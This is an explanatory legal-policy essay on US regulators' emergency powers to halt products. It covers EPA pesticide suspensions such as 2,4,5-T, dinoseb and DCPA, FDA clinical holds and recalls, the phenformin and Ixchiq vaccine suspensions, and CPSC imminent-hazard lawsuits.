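EPA issued its first emergency orders on 28 February 1979, against the herbicides 2,4,5-T and Silvex. Both contained traces of TCDD, a contaminant that killed animal fetuses at extremely low doses. The previous summer, nine women around Alsea, Oregon, had told EPA that forest spraying had caused their miscarriages. Ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, studied the cases and all concluded that the data did not demonstrate a causal link.

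EPA then commissioned a larger study from Colorado State University. The researchers compared six years of hospital records from the sprayed region with records from eastern Oregon. They found a higher rate of miscarriage in the sprayed region, with a peak in June, two or three months after the heaviest spraying. They warned that correlation does not necessarily mean causation.

Dow Chemical asked a federal court in Michigan to stay the orders. It pointed out that the study counted only miscarriages treated in hospital, and that doctors in one region might have sent patients there more often. Its experts added that the result might depend on an unusual number of miscarriages in a single month, June 1976. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), Judge Harvey thought that several of Dow's criticisms called the study into serious question, but he refused the stay because Dow had not shown "a complete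 lack of foundation" for EPA's conclusions. He ruled "with great reluctance" and said he would not have ordered the suspensions himself.

FIFRA does not define "emergency", so Harvey supplied a definition, using the comparison with a temporary restraining order that EPA still makes. An emergency exists if there is a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. He told judges to examine five factors:

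- how serious the harm is
- how immediate it is
- how probable it is
- what the public gains from continued use in the meantime
- what information the agency had when it decided

EPA organised its DCPA findings under the same headings 45 years later. The list adds a deadline and a check on the quality of the evidence to the expected-cost rule.

The timing favoured EPA, because the main spraying season began in March. The herbicide's benefits were also easy to weigh, because EPA found that other herbicides would be adequate for a few months and Dow's side offered little evidence about so short a period.

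EPA had no human study of Silvex. It suspended Silvex because of the animal evidence, its chemical similarity to 2,4,5-T and the likelihood that users would switch to it. Harvey found "minimal evidence" for the suspension and let it stand. Suspending a likely substitute at the same time avoids the kind of mistake the petroleum industry later made with MTBE, but it also means halting a second product on evidence that comes largely from the first.

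### Neglected benefits: dinoseb

Dinoseb was a weedkiller that early studies linked to birth defects and male sterility. EPA issued an emergency order against it on 7 October 1986. Farmers and food processors in the Pacific Northwest sued, and the Ninth Circuit decided their case, *Love v. Thomas*, in 1988. Both courts that heard the case accepted that EPA had reason to worry about dinoseb's health effects, but EPA lost because of how it had assessed dinoseb's benefits.

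EPA's economists had about two weeks to evaluate nearly a hundred uses of dinoseb. They began with the largest crops and ran out of staff when they reached green peas and snap beans, which each accounted for about 2 percent of national use. They never evaluated raspberries and related berries, although the Northwest grew 95 percent of the country's commercial crop. The growers estimated they would lose $39.2 million in a year.

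EPA had assumed that northwestern farmers would manage about as well as those in states such as Wisconsin. But it knew that dinoseb was the only product that worked against black nightshade, a weed whose poisonous berries are about the size of peas. Processors would reject any harvest that contained them.

Judge Kozinski wrote that EPA could not do "even a rough and ready balancing" without investigating these effects. He accepted that the danger to farmworkers might still justify the suspension. But the northwestern growers would not spray until March or April, and EPA estimated that a suspension hearing would take four months, so it could have held one over the winter. Kozinski added that when human health is imminently threatened, EPA need not study every affected region before it acts.

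The trial judge wrote a compromise that allowed dinoseb on four groups of crops, banned aerial spraying and barred women under 45 from the work. The Ninth Circuit thought the compromise was careful and said it would normally be appropriate. It vacated the compromise because FIFRA allows a judge only to stay an emergency order or leave it in force. A court that finds an order badly reasoned must choose between the whole ban and no ban, unless EPA rewrites the order. In June 1988 EPA cancelled dinoseb but allowed restricted use of existing stocks, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed that decision in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*.

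Harvey and Kozinski applied the same deferential standard of review. A company challenging an emergency order will therefore usually do better to look for the pesticide's benefits in a particular region and season that EPA ignored than to dispute the science. The official writing the order may benefit more from a short, honest study of who will lose what over the next few months than from another toxicology report.

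### DCPA: the evidence

The DCPA order of August 2024 was EPA's first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. It depended mainly on one study of thyroid hormones in pregnant rats and their fetuses. The fetuses had lower hormone levels when their mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day, but the mothers showed no adverse thyroid effects even at 10 milligrams. A pregnant farmworker could therefore feel well while her exposure harmed the fetus.

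At 0.1 milligrams, the rat fetuses showed no effect either. EPA divided this dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The resulting target is 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day.

EPA reports exposure as a "margin of exposure", which is the starting dose divided by the dose a person is estimated to receive. A margin of 100 meets the target, and smaller margins are worse. The worst cases in the order are as follows.

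| Who is exposed | Margin of exposure | Daily dose (mg/kg) | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler, with the best available protection | 0.065 | 1.5 | about 1,540 |
| Worker in a treated field on the day of spraying | 0.08 | 1.25 | 1,250 |
| Neighbour at the field edge | 0.4 | 0.25 | 250 |

In its news release, EPA gave much lower figures, estimating that some pregnant handlers could receive four to 20 times the dose it considers safe for the fetus, which corresponds to margins of 25 down to 5. It did not specify which tasks or equipment that range covered.

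In the worst tasks, handlers and field workers could receive more than 1 milligram, the dose that lowered hormone levels in the rat fetuses, so EPA's case for those tasks does not depend on the hundredfold safety factor. The rest of its argument was less direct. EPA modelled the exposures and relied on general medical research to link disturbed fetal hormones to low birth weight, lower IQ and poorer motor skills. It had no study of children whose mothers had worked with DCPA, and noted that nobody was likely to trace such a child's problems to a pesticide. It called the risk "significant" without estimating its probability. This evidence is weaker than proof of injury but stronger than the mouse studies that satisfied the D.C. Circuit in 1975, because the estimated human doses reached the dose that harmed animals.

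Growers used DCPA throughout the year, so people would have been exposed during a hearing in any season. The timing problem that defeated the dinoseb order therefore did not arise.

### DCPA: the benefits and the rejected restrictions

EPA cited *Love v. Thomas* and had evidently learned from it. It consulted the Department of Agriculture, drew on a University of California report and assessed each group of crops separately. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to 20 percent of their gross revenue. Growers who sow broccoli and cabbage directly would pay about $40 more per acre, or 1 percent of revenue, if they could hire people to weed by hand, and might lose over $700 per acre if they could not. Growers of green onions and leeks in California had no registered alternative to use before the crop came up. Because these vegetables are traded internationally, EPA expected their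 prices to barely move, so shoppers would see almost no effect and growers could not pass on their costs.

AMVAC, the only manufacturer, proposed a series of restrictions to keep the product in use. By May 2024 it was offering to limit use to radishes, broccoli and related crops in California and Arizona, with enclosed equipment, 200-foot buffers and no spraying over transplanted seedlings. EPA accepted that these measures would address its concerns about neighbours and field workers, but not about handlers. If handlers sprayed only narrow bands along the rows, their margins would be 32 to 41. Adding a daily limit on the amount each handled would raise the margin to 98, just short of the target of 100.

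EPA rejected the daily limit because nobody could enforce it. One person may mix, load, spray, clean and repair on the same day, and growers do not have to record how much each worker handles. This is a reasonable objection to the limit but a less convincing reason to suspend every use. If every handler ignored the daily limit but followed the other restrictions, the margin would be 32. The dose would then be about three times EPA's target but about 1/320 of the dose that affected the rats. EPA did not explain why that would create a substantial likelihood of serious harm.

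A better argument for EPA was that growers already held stocks of DCPA, and the approved label still allowed the old uses. AMVAC had also stopped selling DCPA only voluntarily, so it could have resumed at any time. An immediate ban dealt with both problems. EPA could still have approved a narrower label afterwards, and AMVAC could have argued for one at a hearing, but the company chose voluntary cancellation instead. FIFRA requires EPA to allow 30 days for public comments on a cancellation request. For pesticides with minor farm uses, EPA may also have to wait 180 days, unless the company asks it not to or continued use would be unreasonably harmful.

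### The suspension that needed no proof of danger

EPA had already suspended DCPA on 22 August 2023, without having to show that it was dangerous. In 2013 EPA had ordered AMVAC to submit more than 20 studies. In April 2022 it gave notice that it would suspend the technical-grade product, from which manufacturers make the finished herbicide, because many of the studies were missing. AMVAC delivered the overdue thyroid study four months later, but other data were still missing, and EPA suspended the product after an administrative hearing. It lifted the suspension in November 2023, after AMVAC had submitted enough of the missing data.

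AMVAC was responsible for much of the delay, but EPA could have acted sooner. By 1999, EPA had seen signs that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats, but it didn't demand the decisive study until 2013. After the January 2016 deadline passed, it waited another six years to threaten suspension. AMVAC responded quickly to that threat in 2022, which suggests that an earlier one might have produced the study years sooner.

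A duty to prove safety is effective only if the product comes off the market when the proof is late. In principle, AMVAC bore the burden of persuasion for its registration at all times, but the registration remained valid while the evidence was missing. AMVAC therefore lost nothing by waiting, and the burden did little to protect anyone during those years.

A missing-data suspension can halt a safe product over paperwork, but the company can end it by filing the data, as AMVAC did in three months. The more serious weakness is that the suspension must end when the data arrive, even if they are alarming. EPA published its assessment of the thyroid risk in May 2023, finding that DCPA endangered fetuses. It still lifted the missing-data suspension six months later, and did not issue the emergency order until nine months after that.

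EPA spent much of that time negotiating restrictions and studying the pesticide's benefits. An ordinary suspension at the pace of the 1970s cases would have taken two to five months, so EPA could probably have finished one in 2023. An agency that suspends a product for missing data should decide, before the data arrive, what result would lead directly to a suspension on safety grounds.

### Paying for suspended stocks

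FIFRA also lets people who own stocks of a pesticide recover their losses if EPA suspends it as an imminent hazard and later cancels it (U.S. Code, *Indemnities*). The payment is capped at the lower of what they paid for the pesticide and its market value. It does not cover lost crops or profits. A manufacturer gets nothing if it knew facts showing that the pesticide failed the registration standard and kept producing without promptly telling EPA.

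Since 1988, the source of compensation has depended on who is claiming it. Farmers and other end users draw on a standing federal fund. Dealers generally recover the purchase price from whoever sold them the product, unless the seller had warned them in writing that it would not refund them. Manufacturers can be paid only if Congress approves a specific sum in advance, and EPA must first explain the suspension and its estimated cost to four congressional committees.

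These indemnity rules could make EPA reluctant to suspend a pesticide, because the government owes no indemnities when EPA cancels without suspending or suspends for missing data. The effect on EPA's own budget should be small, since farmers' claims go to the standing fund and manufacturers depend on Congress for payment. EPA may be deterred more by having to ask four committees for money to compensate the maker of a dangerous product.

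The rules also affect what EPA does with existing stocks. The government owes nothing for pesticide its owner has used up, so it saves money by letting people finish what they have. The D.C. Circuit sent this kind of exemption back to EPA in both of the 1970s cases. With DCPA, EPA banned all use immediately and accepted that growers would have to dispose of what they held.

FIFRA compensates owners of a suspended pesticide only if EPA later cancels it. If EPA instead finds that the product was safe enough, owners get their stocks back but no payment, even if they have missed the season when they needed them. A legislature that wanted regulators to act early on incomplete evidence, without making growers pay for the errors, would compensate owners for mistaken suspensions rather than for justified ones.

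## Stopping a drug trial or an approved medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial on much weaker grounds than the government needs to stop sales of an approved medicine. A trial exposes people to a drug not yet shown to work, so FDA may halt it because the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. After approval, patients and doctors come to rely on the medicine, and officials must point to a danger to stop sales. More senior officials also make the decision.

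| What stops | What the official must conclude | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | The risk is unreasonable and significant, or there is too little information to assess it | Usually the director of an FDA review division |
| Licensed vaccine or other biologic | There are reasonable grounds to believe that the licence could be revoked and that health is in danger as a result | Director of an FDA centre |
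| Approved drug | There is an imminent hazard to public health | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who cannot delegate the decision |

Vaccines have their own row because they are biologics, medicines derived from living organisms, which Congress regulates under a separate statute. The threshold for suspending biologics is lower, probably more because of that legal history than because of a considered view of their dangers. There is some justification for a lower threshold for vaccines, since healthy people take them and have less to gain from a risky product than sick people do.

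### Clinical holds

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one that has begun. Before testing an unapproved drug on people, the sponsor, usually the manufacturer, files an investigational new drug application. If FDA does not object within 30 days, the sponsor may start. FDA can impose a hold during those 30 days or at any time afterwards.

The grounds depend on how far testing has progressed. Phase 1 trials are the first in humans and generally involve 20 to 80 people, according to the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives five grounds for holding one:

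- The people in the trial face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators are not qualified to run it.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women who have the disease because the drug might harm their fertility or future children. (Some exceptions apply.)

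Phase 2 trials usually involve up to several hundred people, and Phase 3 trials can involve several thousand. FDA can hold either kind on any of the Phase 1 grounds, or because the design is clearly too weak to meet the trial's objectives. The design ground doesn't require FDA to find that the drug is unusually dangerous, because even ordinary risks to participants aren't justified if the trial can't meet its objectives.

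A hold differs most from the other emergency powers in that FDA can impose one because it has too little information. Suppose a sponsor wants to give volunteers a drug for six months but has tested it on animals for only two weeks, so nobody knows whether the longer course would damage the liver. If FDA had to prove danger, it could not stop the trial, but the hold rules let it delay the trial until the sponsor supplies the missing study. FDA's own examples include an impurity that the sponsor has described too poorly for anyone to assess its hazard.

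The sponsor therefore loses out while the uncertainty lasts and has a reason to resolve it quickly. The manufacturer of DCPA had no such reason, because it could keep selling the product while its decisive study was overdue.

FDA still has to decide how much information is enough, since every first trial in humans involves some unknowns. Under its regulations, the amount needed depends on how novel the drug is, how much research exists, what risks are known or suspected, and the phase of the trial. A sponsor contesting a hold can argue that FDA has asked for more than those factors justify, but it gains little by arguing that FDA has not proved harm.

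A full hold stops all work under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it. For example, FDA can forbid a higher dose but let a lower one continue. When FDA holds a study in progress, the sponsor cannot recruit anyone new. Patients already in the study normally come off the drug, but FDA can let them continue if stopping would be less safe. A hold may do far more harm to someone with a fatal disease who is responding to an experimental drug than to a healthy volunteer.

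FDA tries to settle problems with the sponsor before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can order a hold by telephone but must send a written explanation within 30 days. The sponsor must then respond to every deficiency FDA cited. FDA has 30 days after receiving a complete response to decide whether the trial may resume. The sponsor must wait for permission even if FDA misses that deadline, whereas a trial that is not on hold can begin without a response from FDA.

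A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask FDA to reconsider through its ombudsman and dispute resolution procedures. If every study under an application stays on hold for a year, FDA may declare the application inactive.

In January 2026, FDA imposed a hold on Ixchiq because of a single case. Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and sometimes years of joint pain. According to its manufacturer, Valneva (2026), FDA acted while it investigated a serious illness in a younger adult outside the United States who had received Ixchiq and two other vaccines at the same time. Valneva accepted that a link was plausible but said that nobody had established the cause.

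That would be weak evidence for taking an established medicine off the market, but it was a reasonable basis for a hold because no Ixchiq trial was vaccinating anyone at the time, so the pause did not disadvantage participants. The FDA had suspended the vaccine's US licence five months earlier, a decision that had more evidence behind it but was also more disputed.

### Recalls

Most recalls are voluntary, meaning that the company starts one itself or agrees to FDA's request. FDA then grades the recall according to the harm it expects from the product. "Class I" is one of these grades, though officials and journalists often treat a Class I recall as an FDA order to remove the product.

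| Class | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health |
| II | Temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

FDA scientists choose the class after a health hazard evaluation. They consider whether the product has already injured anyone, whether existing conditions could make an injury more likely, and which people face the greatest risk, such as children or surgical patients. They also assess how serious the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether it would appear at once or years later. These factors correspond to p and L in the expected-cost rule, the probability and severity of harm. The evaluation doesn't include what patients would lose if the product became unavailable, so an official needs more than a Class I grade to decide whether to order a halt.

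The grade affects how far down the supply chain the recall should reach, whether the public needs a warning and how thoroughly the company should check that customers have responded. It does not compel a company to recall its product. If the company refuses, FDA would need a court's help or a separate power to issue an order.

Congress has given FDA such a power over medical devices. If FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm, it must order the company to stop distributing it and to notify doctors and hospitals. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days, after which FDA may expand the order into a recall. This standard is worded almost the same as the definition of a Class I recall, but meeting it leads to a binding order.

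FDA's device regulations define "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. How hard that standard is to meet depends on whether the official must predict injury to a particular patient or to any patient. Suppose 100,000 patients have a device that has a one in 10,000 chance of killing each of them. No individual patient is likely to die, but the device will probably kill about ten people and is almost certain to kill at least one. The regulation refers only to whether "an event" will occur, so FDA can argue for counting across all patients. A drafter who borrows the phrase should specify whether the probability is for each patient or for all patients together.

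Congress gave FDA the power to order food recalls in 2011. FDA must determine that a food is reasonably likely both to be adulterated or contain an undeclared allergen, and to cause death or serious harm. It must first invite the company to recall the food. If the company refuses, FDA can order it to stop distribution, offer a hearing within two days and then order the recall. FDA first used this power in April 2018, after a company declined to recall products containing kratom, a plant-based supplement, that had tested positive for salmonella.

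FDA has no general power to order recalls of ordinary medicines. It can order recalls of controlled substances and of hazardous batches of biologics, but for most approved drugs the government's own emergency power is the Secretary's authority to suspend approval when there is an imminent hazard.

### Phenformin: suspension with a 90-day delay

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin, which let them follow a less restrictive diet and postpone insulin injections. But it could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that is often fatal. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking it off the market. In April 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, to suspend it as an imminent hazard. FDA began ordinary withdrawal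 proceedings on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later.

Califano suspended phenformin on 25 July, the first use of the power. He gave companies 90 days to end general sales. Seven doctors and six of their patients sued to block the order in *Forsham v. Califano*. Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* records the five criteria that Califano applied:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary withdrawal proceedings continued
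- how likely users were to suffer that harm in the meantime
- what risk current patients would face if they lost the drug immediately, given the other treatments available
- how likely the proceedings were to end in withdrawal
- whether the government could protect the public in some other way

The likelihood of eventual withdrawal is similar to what a judge considers before granting an injunction, which is whether the applicant will probably win. Neither the expected-cost rule nor the factors that a federal judge later set out for pesticides include an equivalent. If a drug is likely to remain approved after the full hearing, suspending it makes patients change treatment and then change back.

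FDA's Bureau of Drugs used manufacturers' data, foreign research and hospital reports to estimate that the drug caused 0.25 to 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year for every 1,000 users. About half of those patients died, which put the death rate at 0.125 to 2 per 1,000 users a year. Even the lower death rate was about five times that of other widely used drugs known to cause deaths when properly prescribed. The Bureau projected four to 60 deaths a month. It expected the ordinary proceedings to take another six to 12 months, during which 10 to 700 people could die.

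Multiplying the monthly figures by the number of months gives 24 to 720 deaths, so the estimate of 10 must include some further assumption, perhaps that doctors would prescribe less. The highest estimate was 70 times the lowest, but that uncertainty is a much weaker reason to wait if even the lowest estimate justifies a halt. Most patients had other treatments, and even ten deaths would have been hard to defend for the sake of an easier diet.

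Califano's order let general sales continue for 90 days, so it shortened them by only three to nine months. At the Bureau's monthly rates, that would prevent between 12 and 540 deaths, and more if doctors moved patients off the drug during the delay. Califano accepted some further risk so that patients could switch in an orderly way. He also provided for continued supply to the few for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

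The plaintiffs objected that both arrangements were unprecedented and unlawful. Corcoran replied that any method would be unprecedented, since nobody had used the power before, and that Congress could not have meant it to work only "in an immediate and unequivocal manner". An official with a similar power can therefore write a phase-out and exceptions into the order. This is safer than waiting, because a court may have no power to add them later, as in the dinoseb case.

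To block the suspension, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial likelihood that they could prove it arbitrary and capricious. Corcoran rejected each of their main arguments:

- They argued that an imminent hazard means a crisis. He rejected that reading, as the D.C. Circuit had in the pesticide cases.
- They pointed out that much of the data was old. He accepted FDA's explanation that it had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining the data following the May hearing.
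- They preferred stronger warnings, and the manufacturers had changed the label in January. He found it reasonable to conclude that a label would not reduce use quickly enough.
- They said that other available drugs might be just as dangerous. He saw nothing wrong with dealing with phenformin first.

The patients' loss of their medicine caused him "the greatest concern", but he thought the possible deaths outweighed it.

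His answer about old data matters to any agency that has been slow to act. If delay alone defeated an emergency order, an agency could not use one against a danger it had previously overlooked. But the ruling depended on FDA having learned something from its second look. The case for suspending Ixchiq in 2025 was weaker on this point.

### Ixchiq: a new label, then a suspension

Ixchiq is a chikungunya vaccine that contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA licensed it in November 2023 under accelerated approval, which allows a product to be sold based on an indirect measure of benefit, in this case antibodies in the blood. No study had yet confirmed that the vaccine prevents disease.

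In the spring of 2025, doctors reported serious illnesses among vaccinated people, many of them on La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean where older residents were being vaccinated during a large outbreak. In May, US officials recommended pausing the vaccine's use in people aged 60 and over. On 6 August, after a benefit-risk assessment, the FDA lifted the pause and approved a stricter label that limited the vaccine to people at high risk of exposure and advised against it for most US travellers (FDA, 2025).

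Sixteen days later, FDA suspended the licence. Its suspension letter (FDA, 2025) relied on a regulation that requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that a ground for revoking the licence exists and that health is in danger as a result. The danger need not be imminent. FDA's ground was that the vaccine was not safe for all of its intended uses. Read literally, that ground allows FDA to halt a product for everyone because it endangers one of the groups it is meant for.

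Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible for biologics, explained his reasons in a memorandum, *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*. He counted 32 serious cases, including 21 hospitalisations and three deaths. In 26 of the cases, the symptoms resembled chikungunya, and five patients had tested positive for the vaccine strain of the virus.

Four of the 32 reports had played no part in the label decision. A woman of 70 had fever and joint pain, a man of 82 had joint and muscle pain and weakness, and a man of 72 developed vertigo and numbness 23 days after vaccination. Prasad gave most weight to the fourth, a man of 55 whose only known condition was high blood pressure. He had fever, headache and sensitivity to light, which suggested meningitis or encephalitis, but he was recovering. The report included no test result for the virus. He was the seventh person under 65 with a serious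 reaction and the sixth whose symptoms resembled chikungunya. Prasad took this as confirmation that the danger was not confined to older people with chronic illnesses.

These reports were in FDA's database before its decision-makers knew of them. According to the memo's appendix, three of the four, including the one about the man of 55, arrived before 6 August. FDA had approved the label using data that stopped on 16 July. If it had searched the database again before signing, it would have had only one decision to explain. An agency may change its mind about evidence it already holds, but one more untested case is a modest reason for moving from a warning to a suspension in 16 days.

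Prasad considered it nearly certain that the vaccine had caused the illness in the five people who tested positive for its strain. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) noted in its *Assessment report* (2025) that the vaccine virus normally circulates in healthy adults' blood, peaking three days after vaccination and disappearing within 14. A positive blood test in that period is therefore good evidence against natural chikungunya, but it does not prove that the vaccine caused a fall or a case of pneumonia.

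Finding the virus in spinal fluid is much stronger evidence. The case report *Fatal Adverse Event After VLA1553 Chikungunya Vaccination in an Elderly Patient* describes an 84-year-old man on La Réunion who lived independently before he was vaccinated. He developed a fever three days after vaccination, became confused and died. Doctors found the vaccine strain in his blood and spinal fluid. An 88-year-old man who died of pneumonia also had the strain in his blood, but EMA judged the cause indeterminate because he was already in hospital with several other illnesses.

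One well-documented death and a consistent pattern of illness probably gave the FDA reasonable grounds to believe that the vaccine endangered some older people. The evidence of danger to younger adults was weaker because none of the seven had a reported test for the virus.

### Two risk rates for younger adults

The memo contains two estimates of how often Ixchiq seriously harms younger people. One is about 21 cases per 100,000 doses and the other is 485, about 23 times as high.

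The lower figure is a reporting rate. FDA had seven reports of serious illness in people under 65 and an estimated 32,949 doses given to that age group, or about 21 reports per 100,000 doses. *Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults* reports the same rate from slightly later worldwide data. Such a rate can be too low because doctors do not report every case, or too high because the vaccine did not cause every illness they report.

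The higher figure comes from a model that FDA staff built in July 2025 to compare benefits and risks for travellers. The memo gives this figure as the rate of "vaccine-associated" serious events, but doesn't show how the staff calculated it. The age pattern also differs, since people aged 65 and over have about six times the rate of younger people in the reports, while younger people have nearly twice the rate of older people in the model.

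The model's figures may come from clinical trials, where researchers record every serious illness, whatever its cause, and compare vaccinated people with those given a placebo. According to EMA, 1.2 percent of trial participants aged 18 to 64 had a serious event, or 1,200 per 100,000. A difference of several hundred per 100,000 between the two groups is therefore plausible, and some of it could be chance. If the figures do come from trials, the two rates measure different things, and FDA should have said so.

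For some travellers, the answer depends on which rate is used. The table compares both rates with FDA's estimates for a trip to an outbreak like La Réunion's. All figures are per 100,000 doses.

| Age and length of trip | Hospitalisations prevented | Serious events in FDA's model | Serious events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, up to four weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Under 65, six months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
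| 65 and over, up to four weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 65 and over, six months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

For a trip of up to four weeks, the vaccine does more harm than good at either rate. For a six-month stay, it does more harm at the model's rate and more good at the reporting rate. That favourable result depends on FDA's assumption that the vaccine was 97 percent effective. At about 50 percent, the benefit for younger people on a six-month stay would fall from 41 to 21, equal to the reported harm. The net benefit would also disappear if doctors had reported only half of the serious cases.

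The comparison is also weak because it sets hospitalisations prevented against all serious events, although about a third of the people in FDA's 32 cases were not hospitalised. It leaves out the months of joint pain that the vaccine prevents, too.

In further calculations, FDA staff assumed effectiveness between 25 and 90 percent and found that the vaccine generally did more harm than good, even in a year-long epidemic. The memo doesn't give the risk rate they used. A study by other researchers, *Characterising the benefits and risks of vaccines approved through accelerated pathways*, judged that the vaccine probably did not cause two of the three deaths. It found that the benefits exceeded the risks for adults aged 18 to 64 in every setting it considered, and for older people in large outbreaks.

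FDA could have made a simpler case. Few American travellers spend six months in an outbreak, and even the lower rate was unfavourable to the vaccine for short trips. *Vaccine Suspension*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that Ixchiq was one of two chikungunya vaccines on the US market, so travellers also had an alternative, which the memo does not mention. An official with two conflicting estimates should check whether the order is justified on the estimate more favourable to the product, and rely on that estimate if so.

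### The maker's reply and Europe's decision

Valneva (2025) pointed out that FDA had lifted its pause only that month, after what the company called a thorough investigation. According to *FDA Suspends U.S. License of Chikungunya Vaccine*, the company also maintained that the new cases were consistent with trial results and earlier reports, particularly in the older adults covered by the label's warnings. This accounts well for three of the four new reports, which concerned people aged 70 or over. It does not fully account for the case of the 55-year-old man, because the label's warning emphasised people over 65 with chronic conditions.

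EMA had reviewed much of the same evidence in July 2025 and kept the vaccine on the market. In May it had barred vaccination of people aged 65 and over while it investigated 28 serious cases, again including three deaths. It then lifted the bar, although that group had suffered most of the harm, reasoning that older people are also the most likely to become seriously ill from chikungunya. It advised doctors to use the vaccine only when the risk of infection was significant, after weighing each patient's circumstances.

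Much of the disagreement comes from who would lose the vaccine. La Réunion had recorded more than 44,000 confirmed cases of chikungunya by late April 2025, and its residents could not avoid the outbreak by cancelling a trip. A mistaken halt would therefore do much more harm there than to American tourists. EMA also relied less on modelling. It concluded that Valneva's benefit-risk model had too many problems to support a proper calculation. It also warned that few younger people on the island had received the vaccine, so the small number of adverse-event reports about them was weak evidence of safety.

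Later evidence gave some support to Prasad's concern about younger adults. In March 2026, EMA strengthened its warning after a healthy young adult developed aseptic meningitis, an inflammation around the brain and spinal cord (EMA, *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)*, 2026). In June, its medicines committee recommended limiting the vaccine to people at high risk of infection (EMA, *Summary of opinion (post authorisation)*, 2026). In October, the British regulator withdrew its authorisation because it judged that the benefits for UK travellers no longer outweighed the risks (MHRA, *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine*, 2026). FDA could not have relied on any of this in August 2025, but the British decision suggests that regulators protecting mainly travellers tend to reach the same result.

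No US hearing tested FDA's evidence. Morgan Lewis notes that the suspension regulation does not directly provide for one, although the related rules on revocation do. FDA asked Valneva to stop distribution voluntarily on 21 August and suspended the licence the next day. It said it would move to revoke the licence unless Valneva asked it within ten working days to hold off. Valneva filed a formal response to the suspension and was still waiting for further information when FDA halted its research application in January 2026. The company then gave up both the application and the US licence, while still defending the vaccine's balance of benefit and risk. FDA revoked the licence on 29 January at the company's request, not as a finding against it.

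FDA's revocation letter, *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026), also released Valneva from a duty to run a randomised trial that would have vaccinated at least 10,000 people and counted severe reactions. About two of those people would have had a serious event at the lower of FDA's two rates and about 49 at the higher, so the trial could probably have shown which rate was more accurate. EMA separately requires a randomised trial of how well the vaccine works, and Valneva said in January that it still intended to go ahead with its planned studies.

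## Asking a court to halt a consumer product

The FDA took Ixchiq off the US market by sending its maker a letter. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees about 10,000 types of household and recreational goods, must instead go to court. Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to sue in a federal district court and ask a judge to declare the product "imminently hazardous". In July 2026 the CPSC filed such a suit for the first time since 1987, over a portable water heater. Customers had reported 235 cases of the heater catching fire.

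### What the government must prove

Title 15 of the U.S. Code defines an imminently hazardous product as one that "presents imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer, or ask the court to seize the goods. The judge can order any temporary or permanent relief needed to protect the public, including a public warning, a recall, repairs or refunds.

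At trial, the judge decides the facts afresh. The government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, as CPSC (2026) acknowledged when it announced the heater suit.

Congress set no standard for temporary relief. A judge would probably apply the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to use that test unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The government would have to show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely without an order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour granting one.

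Since 1990, CPSC has not had to compare costs and benefits before it sues. This exemption covers only the decision to sue, so a defendant can still argue that a risk is reasonable because the product is useful. Government lawyers should therefore have evidence of what buyers would lose without the product.

No court appears to have declared a product imminently hazardous. The Congressional Research Service found no such ruling in its 2018 report *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, and CPSC did not use section 12 again until 2026. The government can cite the pesticide and phenformin decisions, which held that an imminent hazard need not be a crisis. But the judges in those cases were deferring to decisions that officials had already made, and a judge in a section 12 case has no such decision to defer to.

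In 2008 Congress let CPSC halt sales sooner. Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, CPSC may itself order companies to stop distributing a product and to warn the public once it has notified the manufacturer, determined that the product is imminently hazardous and filed suit. It need not hold a hearing first, but it must rescind the order if the judge finds that the product is not imminently hazardous. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress did not expressly let CPSC order refunds or repairs in this way.

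CPSC announced no such order against the heaters. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026), noted that the Commission lacked a quorum at the time, which may be the reason.

### Slower orders, negotiated recalls and warnings

CPSC can also order a recall under section 15 of the Act if a product presents a "substantial product hazard", meaning a defect or a breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The danger doesn't have to be imminent or the injury severe. But CPSC must normally hold a formal hearing first, and *Steadman* implies that it must prove its case there by a preponderance of the evidence. The company can then challenge the order in court.

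This can take years. In July 2024, CPSC found Amazon legally responsible for recalling more than 400,000 products that other companies had sold through its warehouses, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. CPSC issued its final order in January 2025, and a federal court upheld it on 24 November 2026, about five years after the agency began work on the matter. Some of that time went to a new legal question, whether Amazon counted as a distributor, so an ordinary case should be faster.

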